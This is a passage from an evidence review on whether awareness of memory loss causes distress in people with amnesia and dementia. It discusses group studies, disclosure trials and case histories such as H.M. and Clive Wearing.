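Learned reactions of this kind could cause a person with amnesia a good deal of distress that they can't explain. A man who has failed memory tests at the same clinic four times might become tense in the waiting room without remembering any of the visits. But Claparède's case is a single anecdote about avoidance. He did not assess whether the woman was afraid, and people can avoid things without feeling much about them.

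### Reacting to failures without acknowledging them

The man in the waiting room would be reacting to his own memory failures. Psychologists use the term implicit awareness for behaviour or emotion that responds to a deficit the person does not acknowledge. For example, someone might insist that he drives as well as ever but stop driving at night, or give up on a puzzle sooner after doing badly on the last one.

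Most research on anosognosia would miss this because it relies on what patients say about themselves. *Eliciting Implicit Awareness in Alzheimer’s Disease and Mild Cognitive Impairment* points out that almost all the brain-imaging studies rely on self-report too. Mograbi, Huntley and Critchley (2021), in *Self-awareness in Dementia*, cite evidence that children and people with neurodegenerative disease can monitor their own performance without being conscious of it.

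The most direct test of emotional reactions is a 2012 study by Daniel Mograbi, Richard Brown and colleagues of 23 people with Alzheimer's disease and 21 healthy people of similar age. Participants did pairs of computer tasks, one designed so that they would keep succeeding and the other so that they would keep failing. One experiment used reaction-time tasks and another used memory tasks. After each task, participants estimated how well they had done and answered questions about how they felt. The researchers also filmed participants' faces and had the expressions rated.

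The patients judged their performance less accurately than the healthy people did. But failure, compared with success, affected both groups about equally, in their answers and in their facial expressions. The filmed expressions are valuable because, unlike the later ratings in the Iowa experiments, they do not depend on patients' reports of their own mood.

These patients may have reacted to failures they did not know about, but there are other possible explanations. Patients with impaired awareness may still know about some of their failures. A patient who gets two answers in ten right but believes they got five has badly overestimated their score, yet still thinks half the answers were wrong and may be upset about that. A task that people keep failing may also be more frustrating to do, even for someone who never thinks about the score.

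*Eliciting Implicit Awareness* used a version of the Stroop task to test whether patients respond to the idea of dementia when they do not admit to any impairment. People named the ink colours of neutral words, negative words and words related to dementia. If a word's meaning troubles someone, it should distract them and slow them down. Of the 21 patients, 12 were aware of their impairment and nine were not. The aware patients took longest over the dementia-related words, but the differences between the kinds of word were not statistically significant. The posterior cingulate responded slightly more to dementia-related words than to other negative words in the aware patients, and less in the unaware patients. With so few people this is weak evidence, but it gives little sign that the unaware patients were secretly troubled by their condition.

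Some patients show the reverse of implicit awareness: they say that their memory is impaired but seem not to mind, a state called anosodiaphoria. *The dual-path hypothesis for the emergence of anosognosia in Alzheimer’s disease* describes a proposal that places anosodiaphoria on a continuum with anosognosia, from unconcern about a deficit to explicit denial of it. If knowledge of a deficit and distress can each occur without the other, neither is a reliable sign of the other.

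### From forgotten events to the amnesia itself

The film experiments show that sadness about an event can outlast memory of the event, but not that amnesia itself makes anyone sad. The patients and the healthy people were both sad because they had watched sad films. The scenes from *The Notebook* may be an exception, because the film is about a woman with dementia, and a patient who knew about their own amnesia could have taken them personally. That patient's sadness would have been partly about memory loss, but it would also have depended on knowing about the loss.

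The experiments also cover only half an hour, whereas some people with amnesia are distressed for years. Feinstein thought that routine neglect in a nursing home could leave patients sad, frustrated and lonely even though they could not remember why. That is plausible, but it requires upsetting events to keep happening, or the feelings to last much longer than anyone has shown in a laboratory.

People having an attack of transient global amnesia come closer to showing distress without knowing of their amnesia. They are anxious and don't identify memory as the problem, but they know they are ill. A vague belief that something is badly wrong may be enough to frighten a person, so these patients don't show that distress can occur without any belief.

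Group studies of awareness give this view mixed support. If small upsets regularly built up into lasting low mood, people who acknowledged no difficulties should often be depressed. Few of them were in the IDEAL study, but they lived at home, where family may have protected them from many failures. The Dutch nursing-home residents with Korsakoff's syndrome fit the view better, since low mood and anxiety were common even among the least aware. It is not known what upset those residents, and it may have been the nursing home as much as anything to do with their memory.

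## What happens over time, under outside observers, and after a diagnosis is disclosed

Most studies of awareness and distress measured both only once, so they can't show which came first. Many also relied on patients' own answers, which can't distinguish someone who is untroubled from someone who doesn't notice that they are troubled. Researchers have tried to address these problems by asking other people about the patient's mood, by following patients for months or years, and by giving people bad news about their health and measuring how they reacted.

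### Mood as other people see it

Suppose 40 people with Alzheimer's disease are equally depressed, each with six of the 15 symptoms on a questionnaire. Half are aware of their memory loss and report all six symptoms. The other half overlook much of what is wrong with them, including their low mood, and report only two. Their answers would show a strong link between awareness and depression, but the link would disappear if relatives filled in the questionnaire instead. Failure to notice one's own low mood, called affective anosognosia, could therefore produce the correlation even if knowing about the memory loss upset nobody.

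This explanation holds only if people who are unaware of their memory loss also tend to be unaware of their mood, and the evidence on that is mixed. Gallingani and colleagues cite a finding that unawareness of being ill was associated with unawareness of apathy, but not with unawareness of depression. Quack's German dissertation on awareness of illness in Alzheimer's disease, *Krankheitswahrnehmung bei Alzheimer-Demenz* (2007), describes two 1995 studies in which patients and informants agreed fairly well about depression but disagreed sharply about memory.

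A German study of 47 patients by Verhülsdonk and colleagues found much less agreement between caregivers and patients. In about three-quarters of cases, caregivers reported symptoms of depression that the patients' own answers did not show. According to Azocar and colleagues, informants rated less aware patients as more depressed on both scales, with correlations of 0.53 and 0.50, but patients' own mood ratings were unrelated to awareness.

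These correlations are probably too high, because the study used the Anosognosia Questionnaire-Dementia, which includes questions about mood. A caregiver who notices low mood that the patient doesn't report raises the patient's scores for both unawareness and depression, as does a caregiver who is pessimistic about everything. The patients' own ratings showed no link with awareness, which is also a problem for the explanation, because affective anosognosia is supposed to create that link.

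Gallingani and colleagues cite a small study by Linda Clare and co-workers as a second case in which the link reversed when informants rated depression. Among its 12 patients, those who were less aware rated themselves as less depressed, with a correlation of −0.7. The review's text describes the reversed result as based on informants' ratings of the patients, but its table refers to "caregivers' depression", which could mean the caregivers' own mood. If it does, the study provides no evidence about affective anosognosia. It may only show that caregivers are unhappier when the patient doesn't recognise the problem, or that unhappy caregivers judge patients more harshly.

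The link between awareness and depression also held in studies where someone else helped to rate the patient's mood. In *Denial of memory deficit in Alzheimer's disease*, Sevush and Leve interviewed 128 patients about their memory and combined mood ratings from the patient, the caregiver and the examiner. Patients who acknowledged more of their memory problems were more depressed. A study of 36 patients by Seltzer and colleagues found the same with caregivers' ratings. The comparison of early-onset and late-onset Alzheimer's disease, with 268 patients, is better evidence because it used a clinical rating of awareness and a caregiver's report of depression, so one caregiver's pessimism could not easily have produced the result.

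The 28 Alzheimer's studies of depression in Gallingani and colleagues' review can be divided roughly by who rated the patients' mood. More aware patients were more depressed in eight of the 12 studies that used patients' own ratings, and in nine of the 17 in which a clinician or informant did at least some of the rating. (Verhülsdonk's study counts in both groups.) The link therefore seems less consistent with outside raters, though it still appeared in just over half of those studies. Clinicians also have to ask patients how they feel, so their ratings partly depend on what patients notice.

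Comparing both kinds of rating in the same people is more informative. In *Anosognosia is associated with increased prevalence and faster development of neuropsychiatric symptoms*, Wang, Mimmack and colleagues (2024) studied 237 people with mild cognitive impairment, 38 of whom had anosognosia.

| | Anosognosia | No anosognosia |
|---|---|---|
| Own depression score (out of 15) | 1.39 | 1.85 |
| Informant reported depression | 29% | 26% |

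The unaware group rated themselves as slightly less depressed (p = 0.053), but their informants did not rate them as less depressed. Affective anosognosia would produce this pattern, though both differences are small. The Dutch study of Korsakoff's syndrome found a similar mismatch between residents' own answers and nurses' ratings.

These results weaken the view that awareness of memory loss causes distress, because some of the best evidence for that view, including the IDEAL study, comes from patients' self-reports. They only slightly support the view that mood and self-protection determine what people report, because that view is about how people describe their memory, not whether they notice that they are sad.

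### Whether awareness comes before depression

If knowing about their memory loss distresses people, those who are aware of it should be more likely to become depressed later. Gallingani and colleagues cite a study of 107 people with Alzheimer's disease as longitudinal evidence of this, saying that awareness at the start predicted later depression and anxiety. But the summary of the original paper, *Insight in Alzheimer's disease and its relation to psychiatric and behavioral disturbances* (Horning, Melrose and Sultzer, 2014), mentions no follow-up, and Azocar and colleagues list the study as cross-sectional.

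The confusion probably comes from the word "predict". In statistics, one measurement predicts another if knowing the first helps to estimate the second, even when both were taken on the same afternoon. Horning and colleagues found that insight predicted depressed mood, anxiety and apathy in this sense, after they adjusted for general cognitive ability. Their result adds to the evidence for a correlation but does not show whether insight or the symptoms came first.

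Cines and colleagues reported that depression predicted awareness and awareness predicted depression in 104 people with Alzheimer's disease. This may sound like a vicious circle in which each makes the other worse. However, the study was also cross-sectional, and in a simple regression the prediction has to work both ways. If *b* is the slope for predicting depression from awareness, and *c* is the slope for predicting awareness from depression, then

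*b* × *c* = *r*²,

where *r* is the correlation between them. Unless the correlation is zero, neither slope can be zero, and the test of statistical significance gives the same answer for both. Adding the same control variables to both regressions doesn't change this. Finding prediction in both directions therefore reveals nothing about cause beyond what the correlation did.

Some studies followed people over time. Fawzy and colleagues cite one by Sergio Starkstein's group in which awareness predicted the onset of depression, and of an "emotional deficit" that included anxiety, an average of 16 months later. This kind of result supports the knowledge view.

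*Prospective longitudinal study of depression and anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease*, a 1997 paper by the same group with the same average follow-up, gives less support to the idea that awareness sustains lasting grief. Of 62 patients, 19% had major depression at the start and 34% had dysthymia, the milder low mood that seems most like a reaction to cognitive decline. At follow-up, 58% of those with major depression were still depressed, compared with 28% of those with dysthymia, which is not much higher than the 21% of initially non-depressed patients who had become depressed. The patients with dysthymia may have got used to their condition, or the disease may have made them less aware of it. Nearly half of the original 116 patients were not followed up, so the percentages are rough.

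The two most recent follow-up studies used data from the same North American research programme. Wang and colleagues followed 237 people with mild cognitive impairment for an average of 4.3 years, while Fawzy and colleagues followed 112 people with Alzheimer's dementia, mostly for about a year. Both asked informants whether symptoms had appeared. The table gives hazard ratios, which compare how quickly a symptom appeared in the unaware and aware groups. A ratio below 1 means the symptom appeared more slowly in the unaware group. If unawareness protects people from depression and anxiety, the ratios for those symptoms should be below 1.

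| Symptom | Mild cognitive impairment (95% confidence interval) | Alzheimer's dementia (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 1.35 (0.95 to 1.92) | 1.23 (0.45 to 3.34) |
| Anxiety | 0.91 (0.58 to 1.45) | 0.85 (0.38 to 1.94) |
| Apathy | 3.0 (2.2 to 4.1) | 2.82 (1.32 to 6.05) |

Neither study found that unawareness protected people from depression or anxiety. The dementia study was so small that its results for depression are compatible with anything from half the risk to three times the risk in unaware people. The study of mild cognitive impairment makes it unlikely that unawareness halved the risk of depression, at least as informants reported it. In that study, apathy, agitation, irritability and four other symptoms appeared earlier in the unaware group. In the dementia study, the result for apathy was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing 12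 symptoms.

These studies could have missed an effect. The research programme excluded people with high depression scores. In the study of mild cognitive impairment, the comparison group contained everyone without anosognosia, including people whose informants had noticed little decline, so many people in that group may have had no serious loss to be aware of. The dementia study avoided this second problem by requiring both the patient and the informant to report marked decline.

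Both studies also classified people by their awareness at the first and last visits, and excluded those whose awareness had changed. This kept the groups distinct but removed the most useful cases, because people who become aware of their memory loss between visits can show whether that awareness lowers mood.

### People who become aware later

IDEAL provides some cases of this kind. *Changes in awareness of condition in people with mild‐to‐moderate dementia* (Alexander, Martyr and Clare, 2022) followed up the 83 people who had acknowledged none of nine typical difficulties at the start. A year later, 49 were still in the study, and 28 of them acknowledged at least one difficulty. After two years, 15 of the 25 still in the study did. Some people first acknowledged a problem four or more years after diagnosis.

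Only five people were unaware on all three occasions. The researchers matched each of them by age, sex and type of dementia with someone who had become aware by the first follow-up and stayed aware. Depression scores did not obviously differ between the two groups. Quality of life, satisfaction with life and well-being were generally lower in the people who stayed unaware, the opposite of the result from the first round of IDEAL.

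A comparison of five pairs is too small to outweigh one of hundreds of people. Three of the five unaware people also had more symptoms of other illnesses than their matches did, which may have made their lives worse. Some of the apparent gains in awareness may not be real. The researchers selected people with the lowest possible score, then counted anyone who admitted a single difficulty at the next visit as aware. Some would have scored higher the second time just because their answers varied from day to day.

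Still, if many of the gains in awareness were real, they count against the view that the same brain damage removes both awareness and concern. Average scores on a general test of cognition were lower at the follow-ups than at the start, and brain damage from dementia does not usually reverse. People who became aware while their cognition got worse had presumably not lost the systems needed for awareness. They may have been in denial at first, or needed time to make sense of what was happening.

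Most of the other follow-up data show no reliable link between awareness and mood. In a Spanish study of 177 patients, described by Azocar and colleagues, depression was not reliably related to whether anosognosia appeared or persisted over a year. Awareness was also not reliably related to depression at the start or at follow-up in a Brazilian study of 69 people with mild Alzheimer's disease. In the French study of 88 patients, less aware people were still less anxious an average of 21 months later, but this doesn't show whether the lower awareness or the lower anxiety came first.

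### The stage of the disease

Awareness tends to fall as Alzheimer's disease advances. If depressive symptoms also become less common, for whatever reason, awareness and depression will be correlated in any group that mixes early and late patients. Suppose that 70% of 100 people at an early stage are aware of their memory loss and 40% are depressed, while 30% of 100 people at a later stage are aware and 20% are depressed. Suppose also that within each stage, aware and unaware people are equally likely to be depressed. When the two stages are combined, 34% of the aware people are depressed, compared with 26% of the unaware people.

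| | Aware | Unaware |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed, early stage | 28 of 70 | 12 of 30 |
| Depressed, later stage | 6 of 30 | 14 of 70 |
| Depressed, both stages | 34 of 100 | 26 of 100 |

The aware people now appear more depressed, although awareness has no effect on anyone's mood.

*Depressive Symptoms Have Distinct Relationships With Neuroimaging Biomarkers* (Moulinet, Touron and colleagues, 2022) found signs of this in 56 French patients. Half had mild cognitive impairment and half had dementia, and all had raised levels of amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Patients with more depressive symptoms tended to have better memory (correlation 0.36) and higher glucose use in the brain (0.32), both of which suggest less advanced disease. They also tended to be more aware of their difficulties.

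The researchers suggested that patients at a later stage may be less upset because they don't know about their memory loss, or may be just as upset but unaware of their distress. The study can't show which explanation is correct, and its measure of awareness makes the result harder to interpret. Better test performance and more complaints both raised a patient's awareness score, so a depressed patient who complained a lot would seem more aware, even if the complaints were exaggerated. None of the patients had major depression, and the average depression score was only 3.6 out of 60.

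The same study included 35 people who complained about their memory but scored normally on tests. They had about as many depressive symptoms as the patients, and far more than healthy people without complaints. This fits the view that mood influences what people report about their memory, but they may also have been worried about changes the tests missed. Moulinet and colleagues suggest that the disease itself might contribute, because the people with more depressive symptoms had more amyloid. That finding is fragile, because only four of the 27 people with usable amyloid scans tested positive.

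Disease stage probably doesn't explain the whole link between awareness and depression. Horning and colleagues still found the link after adjusting for general cognition, and the study of 141 patients found it in both mild and moderate disease. In Jacus's study, awareness was unrelated to every cognitive score. In the invented example, large differences between the stages produced a gap of only eight percentage points, while the gap in depressed mood between IDEAL's high- and low-awareness groups was about 30 points.

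### Telling people what is wrong

A more direct way to test whether knowledge causes distress is to tell people their diagnosis and measure how they react. Brian Carpenter and colleagues did this in *Reaction to a Dementia Diagnosis in Individuals with Alzheimer's Disease and Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2008), with 90 people who had come to an American research centre for assessment. They measured depression and anxiety before the assessment and again within days of telling people the result. About 69% learned that they had dementia. Depression did not change significantly, whatever the diagnosis, and anxiety fell in most groups.

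The fall in anxiety suggests that uncertainty had caused some of it. Most people who go for a dementia assessment, or are taken by their families, already have some reason to suspect that something is wrong. The diagnosis gives them a name for it and perhaps a plan. Learning the name of the disease may add little distress for someone who has already noticed their memory loss, as the IDEAL results also suggested.

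The REVEAL study, a randomised trial of disclosing genetic risk, gives better evidence about cause. Robert Green and colleagues (2009), in *Disclosure of APOE Genotype for Risk of Alzheimer's Disease*, randomly assigned 162 healthy adults, each with a parent who had Alzheimer's disease, to learn or not learn whether they carried a gene variant that raises the risk. Over the following year, the two groups had almost identical average scores for anxiety (4.5 and 4.4) and depression (8.8 and 8.7). People who learned they carried the variant were more distressed about the test than those who learned they did not.

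Disclosing brain scan results has had similar effects. Joshua Grill and colleagues (2020) studied 1,705 older people without cognitive impairment who learned whether a scan showed raised amyloid. In the short term, the roughly two-thirds with raised levels were no more likely than the others to become depressed or anxious.

In both studies, the researchers enrolled volunteers who wanted the information and screened them first for psychological problems. The REVEAL trial excluded people with untreated anxiety or depression. The people most likely to take the news badly were therefore largely missing. Counsellors or clinicians also explained the results carefully, which an exasperated relative might not do.

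The news also differed, because a healthy person who learns of a raised risk can hope never to become ill and does not have to give up work or driving. Carpenter's study is closer to the question because most of its participants had dementia, but it had no comparison group that went without a diagnosis, and it covered only a few days. Grief may take longer than that to develop, or may never develop in someone who forgets the diagnosis.

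These studies are evidence against a simple version of the knowledge view, in which accurate bad news about one's memory is enough to make most people miserable. People might still become distressed as the loss limits their lives and they understand why, which would fit another version of that view. The studies provide little evidence about the shared-damage view, because they did not compare people with and without damage to the brain systems for emotion. They also do not count against the view that distress needs no knowledge, because that view concerns upsets that happen whether or not anyone explains the amnesia.

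### A trial that could separate the views

A better study would recruit people with stable amnesia, so that changes in disease stage and the prospect of getting worse could not confuse the result. Everyone would have the same rehabilitation and the same amount of friendly attention. Researchers would randomly assign each person to one of two groups. For the first three months, one group's sessions would include regular, accurate explanations of their memory loss, while the other's would cover another subject, such as sleep. The second group would get the explanations afterwards, and anyone in it who asked about their memory would get an honest answer. People who became seriously distressed would leave the trial and get help.

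The researchers would check every week what each person still knew about the loss, because someone who has been told about it may still not know about it. They would record mood from the person's own account and from observers who did not know the person's group. They would also need brain scans, mood ratings from before the trial, and a record of everyday failures and arguments. The four views predict different results for this trial.

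| Cause of distress or calm | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the loss | The informed group becomes more distressed, mainly those who retain the explanation |
| Mood and self-protection | People who start out low acknowledge more loss, and those in denial become tense and resist the explanation |
| Shared brain damage | People with damage to the systems for concern can repeat the explanation calmly, while others become upset |
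| No knowledge needed | Distress follows failures and arguments, and is about equal in the two groups |

More than one of these results could occur. The trial would need about 64 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between them. Severe, stable amnesia is rare, so many hospitals would have to take part. Participants would also have to remember the explanations, and some would forget each one before the next session. If too few people retained anything, the trial would show what it is like to keep hearing about one's amnesia as if for the first time, rather than what it is like to know about it.

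## Patients in whom awareness and distress come apart

Individual cases can show things that group averages cannot. A patient who stays calm despite knowing that their memory has failed shows that awareness alone is not enough to cause distress, and a patient who is very distressed without knowing about the loss shows that distress doesn't require awareness. Awareness could still make distress more likely, even if both kinds of patient exist. The cases in this section are also hard to interpret, because most of the patients were partly aware of their amnesia and most had damage beyond the brain regions that memory depends on.

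### H.M.

H.M. (Henry Molaison) had severe amnesia from his operation at the age of 27 until his death at 82, and he knew that his memory was impaired. The psychologist Brenda Milner (2022) recalls in *Brenda Milner on Early Clues to the Cerebral Organization of Memory* that in 1955 she asked him to remember the number 584 while she went for a cup of coffee. Twenty minutes later he still remembered it and explained the arithmetic he had used to hold on to it. When she then asked whether he remembered her name, he replied, "I'm sorry, the trouble is my memory."

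He also knew roughly how his memory loss had happened. Suzanne Corkin, a neuroscientist who worked with him for five decades, describes what he knew in Trafton's *An unforgettable life*. He knew that he had epilepsy and a memory impairment, and that he had undergone an operation. He had a vague idea that surgeons had done the operation only a few times before and that something had gone wrong with his. It isn't clear how he retained these facts when he forgot almost everything else, but he slowly learned other constant features of his life. For example, he could draw an accurate floor plan of a house he had moved to after the surgery.

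Knowing about his memory loss did not make H.M. miserable. In NOVA's *The Man Who Couldn't Remember*, Corkin says that he was neither anxious nor depressed, and that he treated strangers as friends instead of fearing them. His ageing face in the mirror did not shock him. When researchers asked how he thought he looked, he said, "Well, I'm not a boy." In *Patient Zero*, a review of Corkin's book about H.M., Godwin (2013) describes his moods as usually content but occasionally sad or uneasy. Corkin thought his amnesia protected him, because so much everyday anxiety comes from dwelling on the past and planning for the future. Her description is an impression based on knowing him very well rather than a score on a mood scale.

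He seems less serene in earlier records. During a two-week stay at a research centre in 1966, he rang for the night nurse on three nights and asked, with many apologies, where he was and how he had got there. Milner and colleagues also report that he sometimes felt apprehensive for no reason others could find, and that he often apologised for lapses such as forgetting the name of someone he had just met. BrainHQ, a brain-training company, quotes him as wondering, "have I done or said anything amiss?" He explained that the present moment seemed clear to him, but he worried about what had happened just before it.

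H.M. had reason to worry that he had just been rude only because he knew that he forgot things. Knowing about his amnesia therefore caused him some distress, though it seems to have been closer to embarrassment than to grief.

H.M. could also be upset without thinking about his memory. After his father died in 1967, an uncle took some guns that H.M. had kept in his room for years. H.M. found them missing, could not understand why, and rushed out of the house in anger. He calmed down when someone put them back.

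His calm is hard to interpret, mainly because the surgeon also removed most of the amygdala on both sides. This damage might have left him with little fear, whatever he knew about his memory loss. He may also have noticed or reported less of what he felt. He rarely mentioned being hungry, even when a meal was late, and did not report headaches or stomach aches. But he could still feel distress, including apprehension and anger. His case shows that someone can know about a severe amnesia and be mostly content, though he might not have been content with an intact amygdala.

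### Other people who knew

Milner had already met a patient who was much more distressed by knowing that his memory was impaired. P.B., an engineer from New Jersey, had a second operation for epilepsy in which the surgeon Wilder Penfield removed his left hippocampus. Afterwards he could not say whether his wife had visited that morning or what he had eaten for lunch. "What have you people done to my memory?" he asked. Milner describes him as understandably bitter.

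P.B. and H.M. had similar amnesia, and both knew about it, but P.B. was bitter. One difference is that Penfield operated only on the left side of P.B.'s brain. A post-mortem found that his right hippocampus had also been damaged, which explained the amnesia, but he had probably kept his right amygdala. The loss may also have meant more to P.B., an engineer whose memory had been good enough for his profession and who could blame his doctors for the change. H.M. had already given up work because of his seizures, and his operation largely stopped them. Milner doesn't say how long P.B.'s bitterness lasted, and she met H.M. two years after his surgery, when any early anger might have faded.

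H.C., a young woman with developmental amnesia, is better evidence that a person can be aware of their own amnesia without being distressed by it. She probably lost oxygen to the brain at one week old, and she never developed normal memory for events. In *Memory as Social Glue*, Davidson, Drouin and colleagues (2012) report that she knows about her memory problem and approaches it with humour and acceptance. At 23 she was engaged. Scans showed that her hippocampus was much smaller than normal on both sides, but the researchers list no damage to her amygdala, so a loss of fear doesn't obviously explain her good spirits.

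However, H.C. has never had a better memory to compare with her current one. She grew up, went to school and made friends with the memory she has, and her general knowledge is normal. The view that awareness of memory loss causes distress mostly concerns people who discover that they have lost something, and she did not lose her memory in that sense.

Another of Davidson and colleagues' patients, D.A., developed amnesia in 1993 from herpes encephalitis, a viral infection of the brain that ended his professional career. He remained warm and gregarious, and he uses humour to compensate for his memory loss, which suggests he knows about it. But the infection damaged his amygdala as well as his hippocampus, so his case has the same weakness as H.M.'s.

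K.C. is harder to classify. He was an extroverted thrill-seeker before a motorcycle accident in 1981, but afterwards he was polite and friendly but tranquil, and rarely started a conversation. The accident destroyed nearly all of his hippocampus on both sides and damaged his amygdala, more on the left than the right.

How much K.C. understood about his amnesia is uncertain. He could describe the sort of person he had been before the accident. When the psychologist Endel Tulving asked what his mind was like when he tried to think about the next day, he said it was blank. He could therefore notice that something was missing when a question directed him to it, but he may not have thought of himself as having amnesia when nobody was asking. His calm does not seem to have come from losing all understanding of the future, since Carl Craver and co-workers reported in 2014 that he could still reason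 about the long-term consequences of his decisions.

The change in K.C.'s temperament may be more informative. He was a thrill-seeker before his severe head injury and tranquil after it, so the injury itself probably reduced his drive or emotional intensity. This fits the view that the same damage can remove both awareness and concern, except that it isn't clear how much awareness he had lost.

### Clive Wearing

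In March 1985, when Clive Wearing was in his mid-forties, herpes encephalitis left him with a memory span of seconds and almost no memory of his past. At first he was mainly confused. Sacks, drawing on a memoir by Wearing's wife, Deborah, describes him holding a chocolate in one palm and repeatedly covering it with his other hand. He could feel that it had not moved, but each time he looked, he thought it was a new chocolate.

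Within months, Wearing's confusion turned to agony. He started a diary and recorded every few minutes that he was now awake. At 9:40 one evening he wrote that he had woken "for the first time, despite my previous claims". He then crossed this out and wrote that he had been fully conscious at 10:35, for the first time in many weeks. He filled hundreds of pages this way.

Clive Wearing said that he had not seen, heard, touched or smelled anything, and that it was like being dead. He did not complain of forgetting things. Wilson and Wearing (1995) report in *Prisoner of Consciousness* that for more than eight years he kept believing he had just woken up. If he was right about what upset him, he was horrified at having been unconscious, although he had not been, rather than grieving over a bad memory.

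He knew that he was ill. Servais, Gérard and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective experience of ‘Stream of Consciousness Impairment’ in three patients*, quote a diary entry in which he wrote that "this illness has been like death till now". He may also have had some idea of how long it had lasted. In 1990, five years after the infection, a psychologist recorded him asking, "Can you imagine one night five years long?" The figure could have been a lucky guess, since he later said 30 years when the true figure was 20.

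Sacks also believed that knowledge of the loss had hurt Wearing. In his account, the agony gave way to a deep depression as Wearing realised that his former life was over and that he would not recover. These realisations came in sudden, intense moments that he forgot at once. They could have depressed him if the feeling outlasted the thought, as sadness outlasted the memory of the films in the Iowa experiment. But Deborah found in later years that once she had distracted him from his despair, no mood seemed to linger. It is hard to see how such brief realisations could have kept him depressed for years unless they came very often. Something else may have sustained the depression.

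Clive Wearing's surroundings could have caused his distress. Late in 1985 he moved to a room in a chronic psychiatric unit, where he stayed for six and a half years without ever recognising the room as his. He felt alive only when his wife, Deborah, visited. When she got home, ten or fifteen minutes after leaving him, she would find several messages on her answering machine begging her to come and saying he hadn't seen her for ages.

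Seven years after the infection, he moved to a country home for a handful of people with brain injuries. The staff treated him as an individual, respected his talents and took him off most of his heavy tranquillisers. For the first eight or nine years there he was calmer and sometimes jolly, though he still had angry outbursts and spent most of his time alone in his room. After that he became sociable and talkative. Sacks, who knew him from a documentary filmed in 1986, was hardly prepared for the "dapper, bubbling figure" who opened the door when they met in 2005.

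Wearing was far less distressed, although his memory for events had not recovered and there is no sign that he had become less aware of being ill. This comparison is in one way better than any between two patients, because the man and his brain injury are the same. It strongly suggests that how much someone with amnesia suffers can depend on where they live and who is with them.

The case doesn't show which change helped. The patient's building, staff, medication and companions all changed at about the same time, and he also had many years to adjust. He had learned some things without being able to state them. He could walk to the kitchen or the bathroom but got lost if he stopped to think about the route, and this unconscious familiarity may have made the home less frightening. Sacks suspected that damage to the frontal lobes explained the patient's constant joking. That damage could also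 have made him less concerned about his condition, but the infection presumably caused it in 1985, when he was in despair, so the damage alone can't explain why he became cheerful so much later.

His despair never went away entirely either. On an outing with Sacks in 2005, he briefly lost sight of Deborah in a supermarket and said angrily that he was conscious now, that he had not seen a human being for 30 years and that it was like death. The staff at his home call these outbursts his "deads" and count them to judge how he is doing. Deborah thinks they have become slightly less painful with repetition.

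### Delusion, impaired consciousness or coping strategy

Wilson, Kopelman and Kapur (2008), in *Prominent and persistent loss of self-awareness in amnesia*, offer three interpretations of a case like this: delusion, impaired consciousness or a coping strategy. The distress would be of a different kind under each interpretation.

A delusion is a false belief that someone holds firmly despite the evidence. Wearing's diary was full of records of earlier awakenings in his own handwriting, but he crossed them out. Some of the researchers who studied him in the first decade of his illness favoured the view that his belief that he had just woken up was a delusion, rather than simply a result of his amnesia. Most people with severe amnesia do not insist that they have just woken up, which supports this view. If the belief was a delusion, his distress came from falsely believing that he had been unconscious,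 not from knowing that he had lost his memory. Correcting the belief might have comforted him, if he could have retained the correction.

If Wearing's consciousness was impaired, he was describing his experience fairly accurately. Someone who cannot connect this moment to the one before may feel that experience has only just begun. "Unconscious" would then be his best description of a gap that other people never encounter. Telling him about his amnesia would not remove the gap, and might not change how it felt. But Wearing was plainly awake throughout. He could talk, play the organ and conduct a choir, so any impairment must have been in the continuity of his consciousness, not in consciousness as a whole.

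Third, declaring himself awake may have helped Wearing to cope. Sacks says that Wearing began the diary because he was desperate to hold on to something, and the entries may have given him a moment's certainty. If so, the strategy worked badly, because each entry discredited the last and left him feeling that he had been dead until then. His later conversation looks much more like successful coping. He kept returning to a few safe subjects, such as the Tube, the planets and Queen Victoria, which let him keep talking to people. Sacks thought the old terror would return when the talking stopped.

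More than one of these explanations could be true. A break in continuity might have produced the feeling of waking, the delusion might have come from taking that feeling literally, and the diary might have been an attempt to deal with both.

### The Toulouse patients

For decades Wearing was almost the only known patient with these awakenings. Servais and colleagues have described three more, all from one hospital neurology unit in Toulouse. All three had severe anterograde amnesia and autoimmune encephalitis, in which the immune system attacks the brain. Scans showed signs of inflammation in the hippocampus and amygdala on both sides.

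| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | 50, man | 45, man | 54, woman |
| Description of the feeling | As if he had just woken up, with every perception new | As if he had woken from "a three-minute nap" | "I feel like I'm re-existing today" |
| Reaction to it | Found it strange | Found it strange | Did not seem to question it |
| Anxiety in the case report | None mentioned | None mentioned | Prominent and lasting |

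Servais and colleagues call the phenomenon Stream of Consciousness Impairment, after William James's description of consciousness as a stream without breaks. They suggest that the brain normally uses memory to link each conscious moment to the one before. When the link fails, the person is still conscious, but the present feels like a new beginning. This explanation is close to the second of the three interpretations of Wearing's case.

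The two men's reactions make it less likely that the feeling is always a delusion. Patient 1 called it "fairly surreal", and Patient 2 said it was weird and that he could not believe what was happening to him. A deluded person would not normally comment on how odd the belief was. The feeling can apparently occur in people who doubt it and in people who, like Wearing, accept it.

Doctors recorded lasting anxiety only in Patient 3, who did not question the feeling. If distress came from recognising that something was wrong with one's mind, the other two would probably have been more anxious than she was. But the comparison involves only three people, and the report does not give scores for anxiety or depression. Patient 2 said that he felt lost, which suggests that he was distressed too. Patient 3 had also had a stroke and an earlier episode of amnesia caused by epilepsy, and her doctors attributed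 her anxiety and low mood to the encephalitis. Inflammation in the amygdala might have made her anxious whatever she believed.

The explanation for the awakenings is also incomplete. They do not seem typical of Korsakoff's syndrome or Alzheimer's disease, even though both can cause severe amnesia. Servais and colleagues suggest that slow damage gives the brain time to adapt, whereas a sudden loss on both sides interrupts the stream. But H.M. lost his hippocampus in a single operation, and although he often said that his state was "like waking from a dream", Servais and colleagues point out that this was a stock phrase and not clearly a sudden feeling. They suspect that other brain regions have to be affected too. Doctors may also have missed the feeling in other patients.

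### Whether broken continuity causes the distress

Perhaps the break in their experience is what torments people like Wearing, and knowing about their memory loss has little to do with it. Wearing's own complaints fit this explanation, since they were about the break and hardly ever about his memory. The effect of music fits it too. He seemed normal while he sang or conducted, and Deborah thought that the momentum of the piece carried him from one bar to the next. When it ended, she wrote, he "fell through to the lost place". Music gave him a few minutes in which each moment led to another, without changing what he knew about his amnesia.

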